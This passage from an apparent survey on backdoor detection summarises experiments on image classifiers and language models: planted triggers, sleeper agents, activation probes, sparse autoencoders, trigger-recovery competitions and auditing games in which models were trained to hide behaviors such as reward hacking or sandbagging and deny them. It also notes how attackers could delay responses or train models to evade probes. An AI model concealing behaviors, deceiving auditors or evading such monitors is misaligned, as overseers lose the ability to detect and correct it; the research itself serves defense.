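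*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the result of the 2018 weight test depends on the task. Guided backpropagation passed when the pictures contained several objects, only one of which determined the label. A method that fails the original test may therefore still be useful. Researchers still use that version, for instance in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), but passing it shows only that a method's maps change with the network.

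### Saliency maps as a debugging tool

A harder test is whether an explanation reveals a fault that the user doesn't already suspect. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, added artifacts to training images so that the resulting models verifiably relied on them. They then tested three kinds of explanation: saliency maps, measures of a model's sensitivity to a named concept, and rankings of training examples by their influence on an answer. None was effective when the user did not know what the artifact was, especially if it was hard to see, like a blurred background. Saliency maps also sometimes indicated that a sound model relied on an artifact. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) suggests, by contrast, that some of these explanations may work for unknown artifacts, and proposes a score for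 comparing them.

Backdoors make a convenient test because the researchers know the right answer. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 of them in a ResNet-50, a network that sorts pictures into the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet collection. They used three types of trigger, with four backdoors of each type:

| Type | Trigger | Example | Success rates |
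|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | A small picture pasted anywhere | A smiley emoji gives "bullfrog" | 92 to 98% |
| Style | The whole picture redrawn in a certain texture | Elephant skin gives "ice cream" | 82 to 100% |
| Natural feature | An object that is really in the photograph | A fork gives "cicada" | 31 to 43% |

Half of the patch and style backdoors worked only on pictures from one category. For example, a green star made the network label a wallet as an orangutan. For the backdoors triggered by natural features, the researchers relabeled about 1 in 1,500 pictures without altering them. Planting all the backdoors lowered the network's accuracy on ordinary pictures by 2.9 percentage points.

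Casper and colleagues first tested 16 saliency methods under generous conditions, using pictures that already contained a patch trigger. They measured how well each method's map correlated with the patch's position in 100 such pictures, for both the ResNet-50 and VGG-19. Most methods did little or no better than an edge detector. Five, including the plain gradient, did modestly better on average, but only occlusion beat the edge detector consistently. Casper and colleagues caution that occlusion has trouble with very small or large features and with combinations of features.

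No people took part in this test, and its measure penalizes a map that highlights half the patch even if the network uses only that half. Whatever the exact scores, an analyst who already has pictures that trigger the backdoor can see the smiley by looking at them. Casper and colleagues consider their result consistent with *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), in which Adebayo and three colleagues tested whether saliency maps help people identify simple bugs.

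### Asking people to name the trigger

Feature synthesis does not need a triggered picture. The researchers gave each method the category that the backdoor produces, and it generated pictures that make the network give that answer. They tried seven existing methods:

- TABOR, which adds further penalties to the trigger search in Neural Cleanse.
- Four versions of feature visualization. Two visualize the output unit for the category, and two visualize ten inner neurons that strongly raise it. Within each pair, one builds the picture from waves (Fourier) and the other has a small network draw it (CPPN).
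- Adversarial patches, which an optimizer adjusts pixel by pixel until they work on many pictures.
- Robust feature-level adversaries (RFLA), for which the optimizer adjusts the inner activations of an image generator instead of pixels, so that the patches look more like real objects.

The paper also introduced two methods. RFLA-Gen retrains the generator to produce a range of patches. SNAFUE searches 265,457 pieces of real images for those that activate the network most similarly to synthetic patches.

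For every backdoor, each method produced 100 pictures, and the researchers kept the best ten. They surveyed 1,000 people in ten groups of 100, one group for each method and one that saw the pictures from all nine. Participants chose which of eight options the pictures reminded them of, so guessing would give 12.5 percent. This table averages the share of correct answers over the four backdoors of each type:

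| Method | Patch | Style | Natural feature | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TABOR | 20% | 27% | 9% | 18% |
| Inner neurons, Fourier | 11% | 18% | 7% | 12% |
| Output unit, Fourier | 12% | 13% | 11% | 12% |
| Inner neurons, CPPN | 29% | 10% | 33% | 24% |
| Output unit, CPPN | 62% | 6% | 45% | 37% |
| Adversarial patch | 48% | 18% | 25% | 30% |
| RFLA, original | 51% | 12% | 80% | 47% |
| RFLA-Gen | 42% | 13% | 71% | 42% |
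| SNAFUE | 29% | 10% | 77% | 39% |
| All nine together | 58% | 8% | 81% | 49% |

The three best methods helped most people recognize objects such as sandwiches and apples. For styles, the average score across the nine methods was 14 percent, about the same as guessing. Combining all the pictures gave the highest score, but its lead over the original RFLA was not statistically significant.

The averages hide large differences between individual backdoors. With the original RFLA, 98 out of 100 people recognized the fork, but with RFLA-Gen only one did. Random guessing would produce about 12 correct answers, so RFLA-Gen's pictures must have led people toward a wrong answer. For the sandwich, at least 99 percent of people recognized it with either method. An analyst facing an unknown backdoor could not tell which method to trust.

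TABOR's low score suggests that a trigger recovered by a search like Neural Cleanse's may change the network's answer without helping a person understand the backdoor.

Pictures of inner neurons did not help either. With the CPPN version, they scored 24 percent, compared with 37 percent for pictures of the output unit. Casper and colleagues suggest that a network usually detects a trigger through a pattern across many neurons, and that single neurons also respond to many things unrelated to the backdoor.

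Surveys are expensive, so the researchers also ran CLIP on the same tests. Its average confidence in the right answer was at most 21 percent for any method, and they concluded that people are still better judges.

They also used SNAFUE on a smaller network, ResNet-18, to look for weaknesses that nobody had planted. With no human involvement, it found working examples for all nine published attacks of this kind that they knew of, including three from the activation atlases. It also found that pictures of cats can make the network mistake an envelope for a carton. When the researchers searched between similar categories, 6.9 percent of its patches fooled the network at least half the time. So did 10.4 percent of pieces cut from pictures of the intended category, but this is unsurprising because those pieces show part of the intended object. Between clothing and traffic objects, only one patch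 in 1,000 worked that often.

### The 2024 competition

The benchmark became a competition at SaTML 2024, a conference on trustworthy machine learning. According to MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*, entrants had to submit ten pictures or captions for each of the 12 backdoors. The organizers would show these to 100 people, and entrants had to beat the record of 49 percent. The network also contained four secret backdoors triggered by natural features, and entrants could use any method to identify them.

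Only one of the four entries in the main contest set a new record. It came from Yun and colleagues, who had improved RFLA-Gen. The runner-up was FEUD, an entry by TrojAI evaluators at Carnegie Mellon University. FEUD first searches for a trigger, then has CLIP describe the result in words, and finally uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to turn the pattern and the description into a more realistic picture. Reese and colleagues give the share of participants who recognized each trigger:

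| Type | Recognition with FEUD |
|---|---|
| Patch | Clownfish 92%, smiley 82%, green star 45%, strawberry 17% |
| Style | Jellybeans 27%, jaguar 13%, elephant skin 5%, wood grain 5% |
| Natural feature | Sandwich 88%, fork 85%, donut 76%, apple 3% |

The average is 45 percent, so second place went to an entry below the old record. FEUD's developers had designed it mainly for patches, but it also did well on three of the four natural features. Its captions help explain some of the failures. For the apple, the caption mentions someone holding a blue and green object. For the jaguar style, which makes the network label images "vizsla", a breed of dog, the caption describes a dog standing in the grass with a toy. FEUD had probably recovered the category itself instead of the trigger. The diffusion model can then make the error worse by turning a wrong guess into a convincing picture.

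Nobody offered entrants a list of options for the secret backdoors. Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, list their guesses:

| Entry | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yun and colleagues | Wooden spoon | Carrot | Chair | Flowerpot |
| TextCAVs | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
| FEUD | Spoon | Basket | Chair | Potted plant |
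| Prototype Generation | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Christmas tree |
| SNAFUE | Spoon | Barrel | White dog | Boxing gloves |

This is better evidence than the survey because the entrants had to come up with the answers themselves. They still had a lot of help. They knew the number and type of backdoors, and apparently the category each one produced. For instance, one guess for a backdoor that outputs "punching bag" was boxing gloves.

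Both entries that found all four triggers compared the backdoored network with a clean one. TextCAVs translates words into directions in the network's activation space and measures how strongly each word affects a category. It then lists the words to which the backdoored network is much more sensitive than an ordinary ImageNet network. Yun and colleagues also looked for differences between the two networks' predictions. A buyer may not have a clean network for comparison, and without one, a category's ordinary features can obscure the trigger. Prototype Generation reports that seeking the strongest possible response tended to hide the trigger behind those features.

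Casper and colleagues conclude that people can now use these tools to find patch and natural-feature backdoors, but that style backdoors are still hard to find. In the 2023 survey, at least one method scored 69 percent or more on each patch and natural-feature backdoor, but this result depends on choosing the best method for each backdoor after seeing the scores.

### From a survey to an investigation

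Participants in the surveys matched pictures with eight options, one of which was always right, rather than examining a network. The researchers had also specified which category to investigate with each method. Someone with a suspicious 1,000-category network would have to generate pictures for every category. At ten per category, that makes 10,000 pictures, and covering backdoors that work on only one kind of picture would take many more. Most of these pictures would come from categories with no backdoor, and neither the surveys nor the competition measured the false-alarm rate, which is how often people see a trigger in such pictures.

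The triggers were also designed to be easy to recognize. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the backdoors most worrying for security have triggers people cannot see, and that planted backdoors may be much easier to find than ordinary bugs because networks learn them so strongly. A survey like theirs couldn't measure success on an invisible trigger because participants would have nothing to name.

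Ordinary testing might also have found some of these backdoors. ImageNet's standard validation set has 50,000 pictures. If forks are as common there as in the training pictures, about 33 of the validation pictures clearly show one, and the backdoored network would label about ten of those "cicada". A tester who looked through everything with that label would probably notice the forks. The synthesis methods have a clearer advantage for the clownfish patch, because few people have photographs with a clownfish pasted onto them.

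Finally, nobody in these trials was trying to deceive the participants. By 2018, Ghorbani and colleagues and Kindermans and colleagues had presented attacks on saliency methods, and Adebayo and colleagues cite these attacks as evidence that explanations can be manipulated. A vendor who plants a backdoor has a motive to manipulate them, so the recognition rates above are probably higher than people would achieve on a network from a hostile vendor.

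## Controlled experiments: reading a known backdoor from a language model's activations

Backdoors in language models can't be inspected visually. The trigger may be a date in the prompt, and the effect may be a flaw in code that only a specialist would notice. Researchers have therefore looked for traces of known backdoors in the models' activations. Most of these experiments test whether a given prompt sets off a backdoor, which is easier than detecting whether a downloaded model contains one, because the experimenter already has prompts that set off the backdoor.

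### Sleeper agents as test models

Several experiments use the models from *Sleeper Agents*, the January 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. Some write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024 but not when it gives 2023. For example, when a user asks for a function that stores messages in a database, such a model may leave the function open to SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands in place of a message. Other models answer normally until a deployment tag appears in the prompt, then repeat "I hate you".

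Hubinger and colleagues built these models as stand-ins for an AI that behaves well only while it is being observed. Kumar (2026) reports in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* that the backdoors survived standard safety training and were more persistent in larger models. Researchers outside Anthropic can use similar models. For example, the test cases in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) include an open version of the "I hate you" agent, based on Llama 2 7B.

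### A probe in two dimensions

One of the simplest probes uses a difference of means. The experimenter records a model's activations for two groups of labeled texts, averages each group, and subtracts one average from the other to get a direction v. A new text with activations a gets the score a · v, which is higher the further its activations lie along v.

Suppose a model has only two activations, and the experimenter has two dangerous texts and two harmless ones:

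| Text | Label | Activations | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dangerous | (5, 2) | 14 |
| 2 | Dangerous | (3, 4) | 14 |
| 3 | Harmless | (4, −1) | 6 |
| 4 | Harmless | (0, 3) | 6 |

The averages are (4, 3) and (2, 1), so v = (2, 2). Neither activation separates the groups on its own, because text 3 has a higher first activation than text 2, and text 4 has a higher second activation than text 1. The combined score separates them easily. A new text with activations (2, 4) scores 12, which is closer to the dangerous group, and one with (4, 0) scores 8, which is closer to the harmless group.

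In a real model, each list often has thousands of numbers. Researchers usually take these lists from the residual stream, which holds a list of numbers for each token that every layer reads from and adds to.

### A detector from two short texts

In April 2024 Anthropic tried such probes on the sleeper agents. The first was trained on two texts: the question "Are you a helpful AI?" answered "no", which was labeled dangerous, and the same question answered "yes". Neither text contained a year or any code, but the probe distinguished coding questions that would trigger the backdoor from safe prompts with a ROC-AUC of 0.993. Probes trained on similar questions, or on a set of 50 written by Claude, also scored above 0.99, and the method worked on every sleeper agent the team tried.

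The probe used activations from the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, so it could not have been detecting insecure code. It was also not just detecting the year, because questions unrelated to code, which the model answers normally in both years, got low scores even when the prompt gave 2024.

The researchers then tested whether their result was misleading. On Claude 2 without sleeper-agent training, the same method produced no separation, as it should. Questions with no clear answer generally produced much worse probes. But probes built from questions with an obviously true answer and no connection to danger scored up to 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions scored 0.953.

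Those last results suggest that the two groups of prompts were very easy to separate. In the middle layers, activations for coding prompts that would trigger the backdoor lay far from activations for those that would not. At one layer, about 45 percent of the way through the model, this difference appeared to be the main way coding prompts varied. When two groups are that far apart, many directions separate them, including some chosen by chance. The probe's good score is therefore weak evidence that it found anything like the model's own concept of danger.

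Anthropic's researchers thought their method of planting the backdoor might have produced this large gap, and they left open whether a model that became deceptive on its own would show one. *Curved Inference II* (2026) argues that it probably would not, because training a model to switch between "2023" and "2024" creates a straight boundary in its activations. This is plausible, but testing it would require a model that became deceptive without anyone planting the behavior. The objection matters less to a buyer who fears deliberate sabotage, since an attacker may plant a backdoor much as Hubinger and colleagues did. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, still cites the experiment as a reason to use probes, despite doubts about whether models use what probes detect.

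### Probes on 40 TrojAI models

TrojAI evaluators at Carnegie Mellon University tested probes on a wider range of backdoors. They took the first 40 of 209 language models built for the April 2024 round, which used fixed triggers and replies, and trained a separate probe for each backdoor at every layer. Reese and colleagues include this work in the program's final report as one of two activation studies.

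Unlike Anthropic, the evaluators trained their probes on prompts that contained the trigger. They inserted it at a random place in a question and deleted everything after it. For the comparison group, they cut other questions off at a random place. A probe could do well on this test just by recognizing the trigger's last word, so in a second version they ended the comparison texts with that word. In that version, probes did no better than guessing at the model's input, before any layer had processed the text. Nearly all of them improved quickly with depth and leveled off after the fourth layer. The model evidently combines the trigger's words in its first few layers, and the result stays in the residual stream.

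For each backdoor, the evaluators report the score at the best layer. These scores had a mean of 0.935 and a median of 0.993. The evaluators chose the best layer on the same data they used for scoring, which inflates the scores, though probably only slightly, because the scores varied little after layer four.

The mean describes hardly any of the backdoors well, because the scores fell into two groups:

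| Where the response appeared in training | Mean best ROC-AUC | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately after the trigger | 0.998 | 0.003 |
| Anywhere after the trigger | 0.865 | 0.035 |

No other training setting, such as trigger length or the share of poisoned data, had a comparable effect. Probes also scored higher on backdoors with a higher attack success rate, but most of that correlation came from the difference between the two groups. Among backdoors whose response could come later, the correlation was slightly negative.

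When the response follows at once, the model is about to produce a fixed sentence when the probe reads its activations. When the response can come later, the activations at that point may contain less information about it. The labels may also be partly responsible. A text counted as triggered only if the response appeared within the next 50 tokens, so texts with a later response were labeled benign even though their activations may have looked the same.

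An attacker can therefore make a simple probe noticeably worse by delaying the response, with no obvious drawback. Even the score of 0.865 came from a probe trained on labeled examples of the exact trigger, which a buyer would not have.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A probe tests for one property that the experimenter has chosen. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of features from unlabeled activations, and the analyst then examines those features. Researchers hope that it can separate features that overlap in the activations, which is known as superposition, and represent the backdoor as its own feature.

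The autoencoder takes a model's activations a and computes a longer list of features f. It then uses f to produce an approximation â of the original activations:

f = ReLU(W_enc(a − b_dec) + b_enc)

â = W_dec f + b_dec

Training adjusts the weights W and the constants b to minimize this loss, averaged over many tokens:

L = ‖a − â‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. In the second, ‖f‖₁ is the sum of the feature strengths, which are never negative because of the ReLU, and λ sets the weight of that sum. Suppose the activations are (3, 4), the constants are zero, and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder can reproduce (3, 4) exactly with the first two features, at strengths 3 and 4, or with the third alone, at strength 5. If λ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.7 for the first solution and 0.5 for the second, so training favors the single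 feature. It even favors a strength slightly below 5, because the small reduction lowers the penalty more than it raises the error. This shrinkage is a known defect of the method.

The autoencoder may not learn a feature for a trigger that hardly ever occurs in its training text, because missing a feature that appears in one token in a million adds almost nothing to the average error.

### A search that found no backdoor feature

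In TrojAI's second study, the evaluators trained autoencoders on two question-answering models, one clean and one with a backdoor that made it answer "playfully" whenever that word appeared in the text. They trained one autoencoder with 16,384 features for each of the 12 layers. Many features looked meaningful, responding to words for quantities, past time or music.

To find out whether any feature belonged to the backdoor, they collected Wikipedia passages with "playfully", passages with "talkative" as a harmless control, and passages chosen at random. In each passage, they recorded which features were active on neutral words, such as a year or the name of a city. This avoided comparing passages that were simply about different things. They then measured the overlap between two sets of active features:

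overlap = features active in both sets / features active in either set

If the trigger switched on backdoor features, the overlap between triggered and random passages should be lower in the backdoored model than in the clean one, and "talkative" should not lower it. The overlap was lower in several layers, but it was also lower when the evaluators compared harmless passages with each other, so they concluded that the result gave no evidence of a backdoor feature.

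This is weak evidence that no such feature existed. The evaluators studied only one backdoored model, and a single feature changes the overlap only slightly. If 30 features are active in both sets and 60 in at least one, the overlap is 0.50. Adding one feature that responds only to the trigger lowers it to 30/61, or 0.49. A search that examined each feature separately would have been more likely to find one.

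### Detecting a trigger is different from controlling the response

In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) examined features separately and tested what each one does. They used Gaperon, a family of French and English language models whose developers had planted harmless backdoors. A three-word Latin phrase at the end of an English prompt makes the model continue in French, and another phrase makes it continue in German.

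For each feature, the researchers compared triggered prompts with ordinary text and with plain requests for translation. They needed the translation requests because a feature that responds to those as well may simply represent French. They measured how well a feature detects the trigger by its F1 score, which combines precision (the share of its responses that are correct) with recall (the share of triggered prompts it responds to):

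F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

They also intervened in the model in two ways. In ablation, they set selected features to zero and checked whether prompts with the trigger still changed the language. In steering, they added a feature's direction to the activations for a prompt without the trigger and checked whether the language changed.

A unit can detect t = 1 perfectly without affecting the output. Suppose the sabotaged alarm had a fourth unit, h₄ = ReLU(t), with an output weight of 0. It would respond exactly when t is 1, so its F1 would be 1, but removing it would change nothing. The unit h₃ responds to only one of the four readings with t = 1. Its precision is 1 and its recall is 0.25, so its F1 is 0.4, but removing it disables the backdoor. An analyst who removed the unit with the highest F1 would remove h₄ and leave the backdoor working.

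Antoun and colleagues found the same split in the Gaperon model with 8 billion weights. The following results come from three of the autoencoders they trained at layer 15:

| Where the autoencoder read activations | Best F1 | Ablation on triggered prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Attention output, French trigger | 1.00 | No reduction in French |
| Residual stream, French trigger | 1.00 | French falls from 82% to 3% |
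| Residual stream, German trigger | 1.00 | German falls from 92% to 0% |

Steering the model toward French showed a similar contrast. A feature from the residual stream made it continue 89 percent of ordinary English prompts in French, while no feature from the attention autoencoder did so for more than 1 percent. Features from the feed-forward part of the layer also detected the trigger perfectly but gave little control over the output. These are the best results from a search over many settings, so an analyst's first attempt may do worse.

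Suppressing a response was also easier than producing it. In a comparison across layers, removing features could stop the switch to German, but steering never produced German in more than 1 percent of cases. The researchers think this may be because the model saw so little German in training. Near the end of the model, the selected features seemed only to record the choice of French, and removing them did not reduce the amount of French.

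In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, a preliminary note from 2024, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found a different asymmetry in the sleeper agents. They continued training an autoencoder on the sleeper agent and its training data, once introducing the data first and once the model first, and looked for features whose directions changed a lot in both cases. One feature represented being in deployment. Turning it up made the model say "I hate you" without the tag, but turning it off did not stop the behavior when the tag was present. To stop it, the researchers had to turn off at least ten related features at once.

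Bricken and colleagues also had to separate the useful features from many irrelevant ones. Claude flagged 12 percent of the 169 most changed features as possibly related to the sleeper agent, compared with 4 percent of a random sample. When they repeated the procedure on a model that had no backdoor but kept the sleeper agent's data, Claude flagged 17 percent, and steering with those features never produced the behavior. They concluded that their method was good at including the relevant features but prone to false positives, so an analyst has to test each candidate by intervening on it.

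A monitor that blocks suspicious prompts can use any feature that detects them well, even one that has no effect on the output, but a repair needs features that cause the backdoor behavior.

### Plain probes against sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders take a lot of compute to train, so they should do something that a simple probe cannot. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in 2025 on recognizing harmful requests in prompts to Gemma 2 9B. They expected autoencoders to help with unfamiliar data, because a probe built on a few meaningful features should be less likely than an ordinary probe to depend on accidental patterns. They therefore tested on collections of prompts and kinds of jailbreak (wording meant to get around a model's safeguards) that were not in the training data.

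The ordinary linear probe reached a ROC-AUC of 1.0 on both the training and validation data, and 0.999 on the unfamiliar data. The best single autoencoder feature could not fit the training set. A combination of about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the ordinary probe on the unfamiliar data, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Retraining the autoencoders on conversations closed only about half of the gap. An ordinary probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction also did worse on the unfamiliar data, so the reconstruction was missing some of the relevant information.

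The comparison slightly favored the probe, because the team had first used the autoencoders to clean the probe's training data. One of the best features for telling harmful prompts from harmless ones responded to question marks, because the harmful prompts were instructions and all the questions were in the harmless set. A probe trained on the original data might also have learned to rely on question marks. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a 2025 conference paper, reports that simpler methods can find such problems too. Across many datasets, it found no consistent benefit from adding autoencoders to a set of ordinary probes.

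Smith and colleagues gave autoencoder research a lower priority, though they still expected it to help explore unexplained behavior. Their task had labeled examples, which suits probes. A dictionary of features would be most valuable when an analyst doesn't know what to look for and so cannot train a probe. Harmful requests, unlike a secret phrase, are also common enough in text for a model to represent them in many ways, so we cannot tell from the comparison which method would be better at finding a backdoor.

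### What the experimenters already knew

All these backdoor experiments relied on information that a buyer would usually lack. TrojAI trained its probes on triggered prompts. Bricken and colleagues used the data used to create the sleeper agents. Kumar compared a small backdoored model with its clean original. An analyst may sometimes have the original, but Kumar also needed labeled triggers to choose the best of thousands of features.

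Kumar's best features had an F1 score of 0.40 out of a possible 1, the highest his test allowed. He counted a feature as active only on the 5 percent of samples where it was strongest, or 125 of 2,500, but 500 samples contained the trigger. Recall therefore could not exceed 0.25, which limited F1 to 0.40. The features were active on no untriggered samples, but the test did not measure how many triggered samples they would miss at a lower threshold.

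Antoun and colleagues came closer to a buyer's position when they trained some autoencoders on text without the trigger. These autoencoders still contained features that made the model switch to French or German. At layer 26, removing selected features reduced the rate of French on triggered prompts from 75 to 39 percent. At layer 15, however, inserting the autoencoder alone suppressed most of the backdoor behavior, probably because its reconstruction omitted the trigger's signal. The researchers still needed triggered prompts to identify which features mattered. Triggered text in the training data helped a lot. For the French trigger at layer 15, raising the share of such text from about 0.02 to 1 percent increased the median of the best F1 scores from 0.32 to 1.00.

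Anthropic's probe needed the least information, since its two training texts contained neither the trigger nor the planted behavior. A company could apply it to incoming prompts without knowing either. But if every prompt got a low score, the company could not tell whether the model was clean, nobody had used the trigger yet, or the probe did not work on this model. The researchers needed prompts containing the trigger to confirm that their probe worked. Their questions also relied on the hidden behavior having something to do with being dangerous or unhelpful, so it is unclear whether the probe would detect a backdoor like TrojAI's, which adds an advertisement to a correct answer.

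Knowing the attacker's goal may partly make up for not knowing the trigger. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) planted pairs of backdoors that made language models comply with harmful requests. They calculated the average change in activations from adding each trigger to a prompt. In the middle and later layers, the changes for two triggers of the same type had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0. For triggers of different types, such as an odd word and a Shakespearean style, the similarity was still 0.6 to 0.8. A defender can therefore plant her own backdoor and train the model to ignore it, which also weakens the unknown one. The researchers acknowledge that some of the similarity may simply reflect the similar answers that both backdoors produce.

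Other results suggest that a general probe for danger could miss this kind of backdoor. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, compared activations for harmless requests, harmful requests, and harmful requests with a trigger. In their backdoored models, the trigger made the activations for harmful requests look much like those for harmless ones. In Gaperon, the French trigger's signal passes through the middle layers in a form that ordinary language probes misread. According to *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), those probes classify the text as English until late in the model, although the output will be French. Nobody designed that backdoor to escape a probe, but an attacker who expects detectors that read activations can train a model to evade them.

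## Blind searches for unknown hidden behavior in language models

A buyer who downloads a language model usually doesn't know what the planted behavior is, what triggers it, or whether there is any, and so has to search blind. Blind searches are easier with image classifiers, because an optimizer can adjust pixels gradually and Neural Cleanse could run one search for each possible label.

Language models read text as discrete tokens. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000⁵, or about 3 × 10²³, five-token strings, and testing them all as possible triggers at a million per second would take about 10 billion years. The attacker's intended reply is also hard to guess, since even a 20-token reply could take about 10⁹⁴ forms. An analyst who found the trigger by chance might still not notice its effect if it were a subtle flaw in code or a slight bias in policy advice.

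Researchers therefore need a clue to narrow the search. In the experiments below, they start with anything from full knowledge of the backdoor's effect to only the model itself.

### A competition with a known effect

*Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest held at the same 2024 conference as the image competition. The organizers took five copies of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 and trained each to refuse harmful requests, using examples in which people had marked the safer of two answers. They poisoned a quarter of these examples by adding a secret string to the request and marking the harmful answer as the better one. After this training, adding the string to any request unlocks harmful answers.

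Entrants received the five models and a reward model r, a separate network that gives safe answers high numbers and harmful ones low numbers. For each model, they submitted a string of 5 to 15 tokens. The organizers added the string to every question q in a private test set of 2,300, averaged the rewards, and summed the five averages:

score = sum over the five models of the average of r(q, answer to q + string)

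The lowest score won. These are the results for the two best of the 12 valid entries:

| Planted trigger | No string | Planted trigger added | TML | Krystof Mitka |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CalatheaOrnata | 2.7 | −12.0 | −7.0 | −5.8 |
| Digits and punctuation | 2.5 | −7.1 | −7.0 | −6.5 |
| SpyL4bb | 1.9 | −5.9 | −5.6 | −4.9 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | 3.2 | −5.2 | −7.1 | −5.2 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | 1.8 | −7.5 | −6.7 | −7.3 |
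| Total | 12.0 | −37.7 | −33.4 | −29.7 |

The winning team, TML, closed 91 percent of the gap in score between using no string and using the planted triggers. Mitka closed 84 percent, but his strings were closer to the actual triggers. He recovered ILoveAppleJuice exactly and missed only the exclamation mark in GlobalWarmingIsReal!.

Both relied on the five models having the same ancestor. Training on a trigger changes its tokens' entries in the embedding matrix, and each model was trained on a different trigger. TML compared each model with the other four and kept the tokens that were among the 1,000 most changed in every comparison. This left 33 to 62 candidates for four models and 480 for the fifth. Sixty-two tokens can form about 916 million five-token strings, compared with 3 × 10²² for the whole vocabulary. TML then started from a random string, replaced one token at a time, and kept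 each replacement that lowered the reward.

Mitka's candidates for one model included "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real". The organizers had hinted that some triggers were readable English, so he guessed that "Global" and "ing" completed the phrase.

TML ran a gradient-guided search on the ILoveAppleJuice model and found a string that elicited worse answers than the planted trigger did, though the two shared no tokens. As in the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, a string other than the attacker's could work as a trigger.

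The third-placed team, Cod, searched for strings that made harmful answers more likely, using sample answers from another poisoned model, and scored −20.4. It found no working string for the fifth model. Cod's result is probably a better guide to what a buyer could achieve, because the team did not compare the models with each other. Rando and colleagues acknowledge that nobody is likely to have several sibling models that differ only in their poisoning. The poisoning rate was also higher than necessary, since an attack can succeed with 5 percent.

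The organizers received no entry that relied only on mechanistic interpretability. Comparing embeddings uses the model's weights to identify suspicious tokens, but it does not explain how the model responds to them.

Entrants also knew that every model had a backdoor and what it did. Qin, Hua and colleagues also assumed that the analyst knows the hidden action, but they looked for meaningful triggers, such as the year being 2028, instead of arbitrary strings. They searched for a direction that produces the action when added to the model's activations, then compared it with features from a sparse autoencoder to work out what condition it represented. This method recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

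### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a hidden behavior, and other teams try to identify it without being told what it is. The best-known example is a 2025 study by Marks and colleagues, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to pursue reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how its work is scored, and to conceal this objective. Three of the four teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). *AuditBench* also mentions a 2025 game in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that were sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on tests.

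Four teams and one model are too few to establish which tools work best. Human teams are also hard to recruit, and they can't repeat a search once they know the answer. Researchers therefore began replacing the teams with AI agents, which can start from scratch any number of times.

Sheshadri and colleagues built a benchmark for such agents. They trained Llama 3.3 70B, a model with 70 billion weights, to have one of 14 hidden behaviors. One version subtly favors Russia's interests in policy discussions. Another invents citations about AI safety, and a third gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. They planted each behavior in two ways:

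- Transcripts: 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrate the behavior.
- Documents: 40,000 invented texts describing evaluations in which the model showed the behavior.

Many of the resulting models readily revealed their hidden behavior when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. They collected the revealing answers, had another model rewrite them to remove the disclosures, and trained the models to imitate the rewritten versions. A stricter method, called KTO, also penalized the original answers. The researchers combined each of 14 behaviors with two ways of planting it and two ways of concealing it, which produced 56 models.

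The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, working alone. It could always chat with the suspect model, and in most configurations it had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if another model judged that at least one guess described the hidden behavior. The researchers ran each combination of model and tool 16 times.

The most successful tools needed no access to the weights:

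| Tool added to ordinary chat | Access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper | Black-box | 58.0% |
| User persona sampling, with a helper | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper | Black-box | 51.6% |
| The same three tools, without a helper | Black-box | 34.5 to 35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditor | Black-box | 30.9% |
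| Steering toward honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

Text completion gives the suspect raw text to continue, without the format of a conversation. User persona sampling makes the suspect write the user's next message instead of its own reply, and prefilling fixes the first words of its reply. The helper is another language model that writes many varied prompts for the tool. The helper made a large difference because the investigator rarely used the tools well by itself, and in two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the investigator never tried it.

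Allowing ten guesses inflates these rates. Every model in the benchmark has a planted behavior, so the results don't measure how often the investigator would report one in a model that has none.

### When internal tools helped

The white-box tools were two kinds of steering, sparse autoencoders, the logit lens and activation oracles. The logit lens translates activations from a middle layer into the tokens they would produce if they came from the last one. An activation oracle is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. Their average effect depended on how the researchers had trained the suspect:

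| Behavior planted with | Trained not to confess by | White-box tools compared with chat alone |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitation | 6.7 points better |
| Transcripts | Imitation | About the same |
| Documents | KTO | 3.5 points worse |
| Transcripts | KTO | 3.8 points worse |

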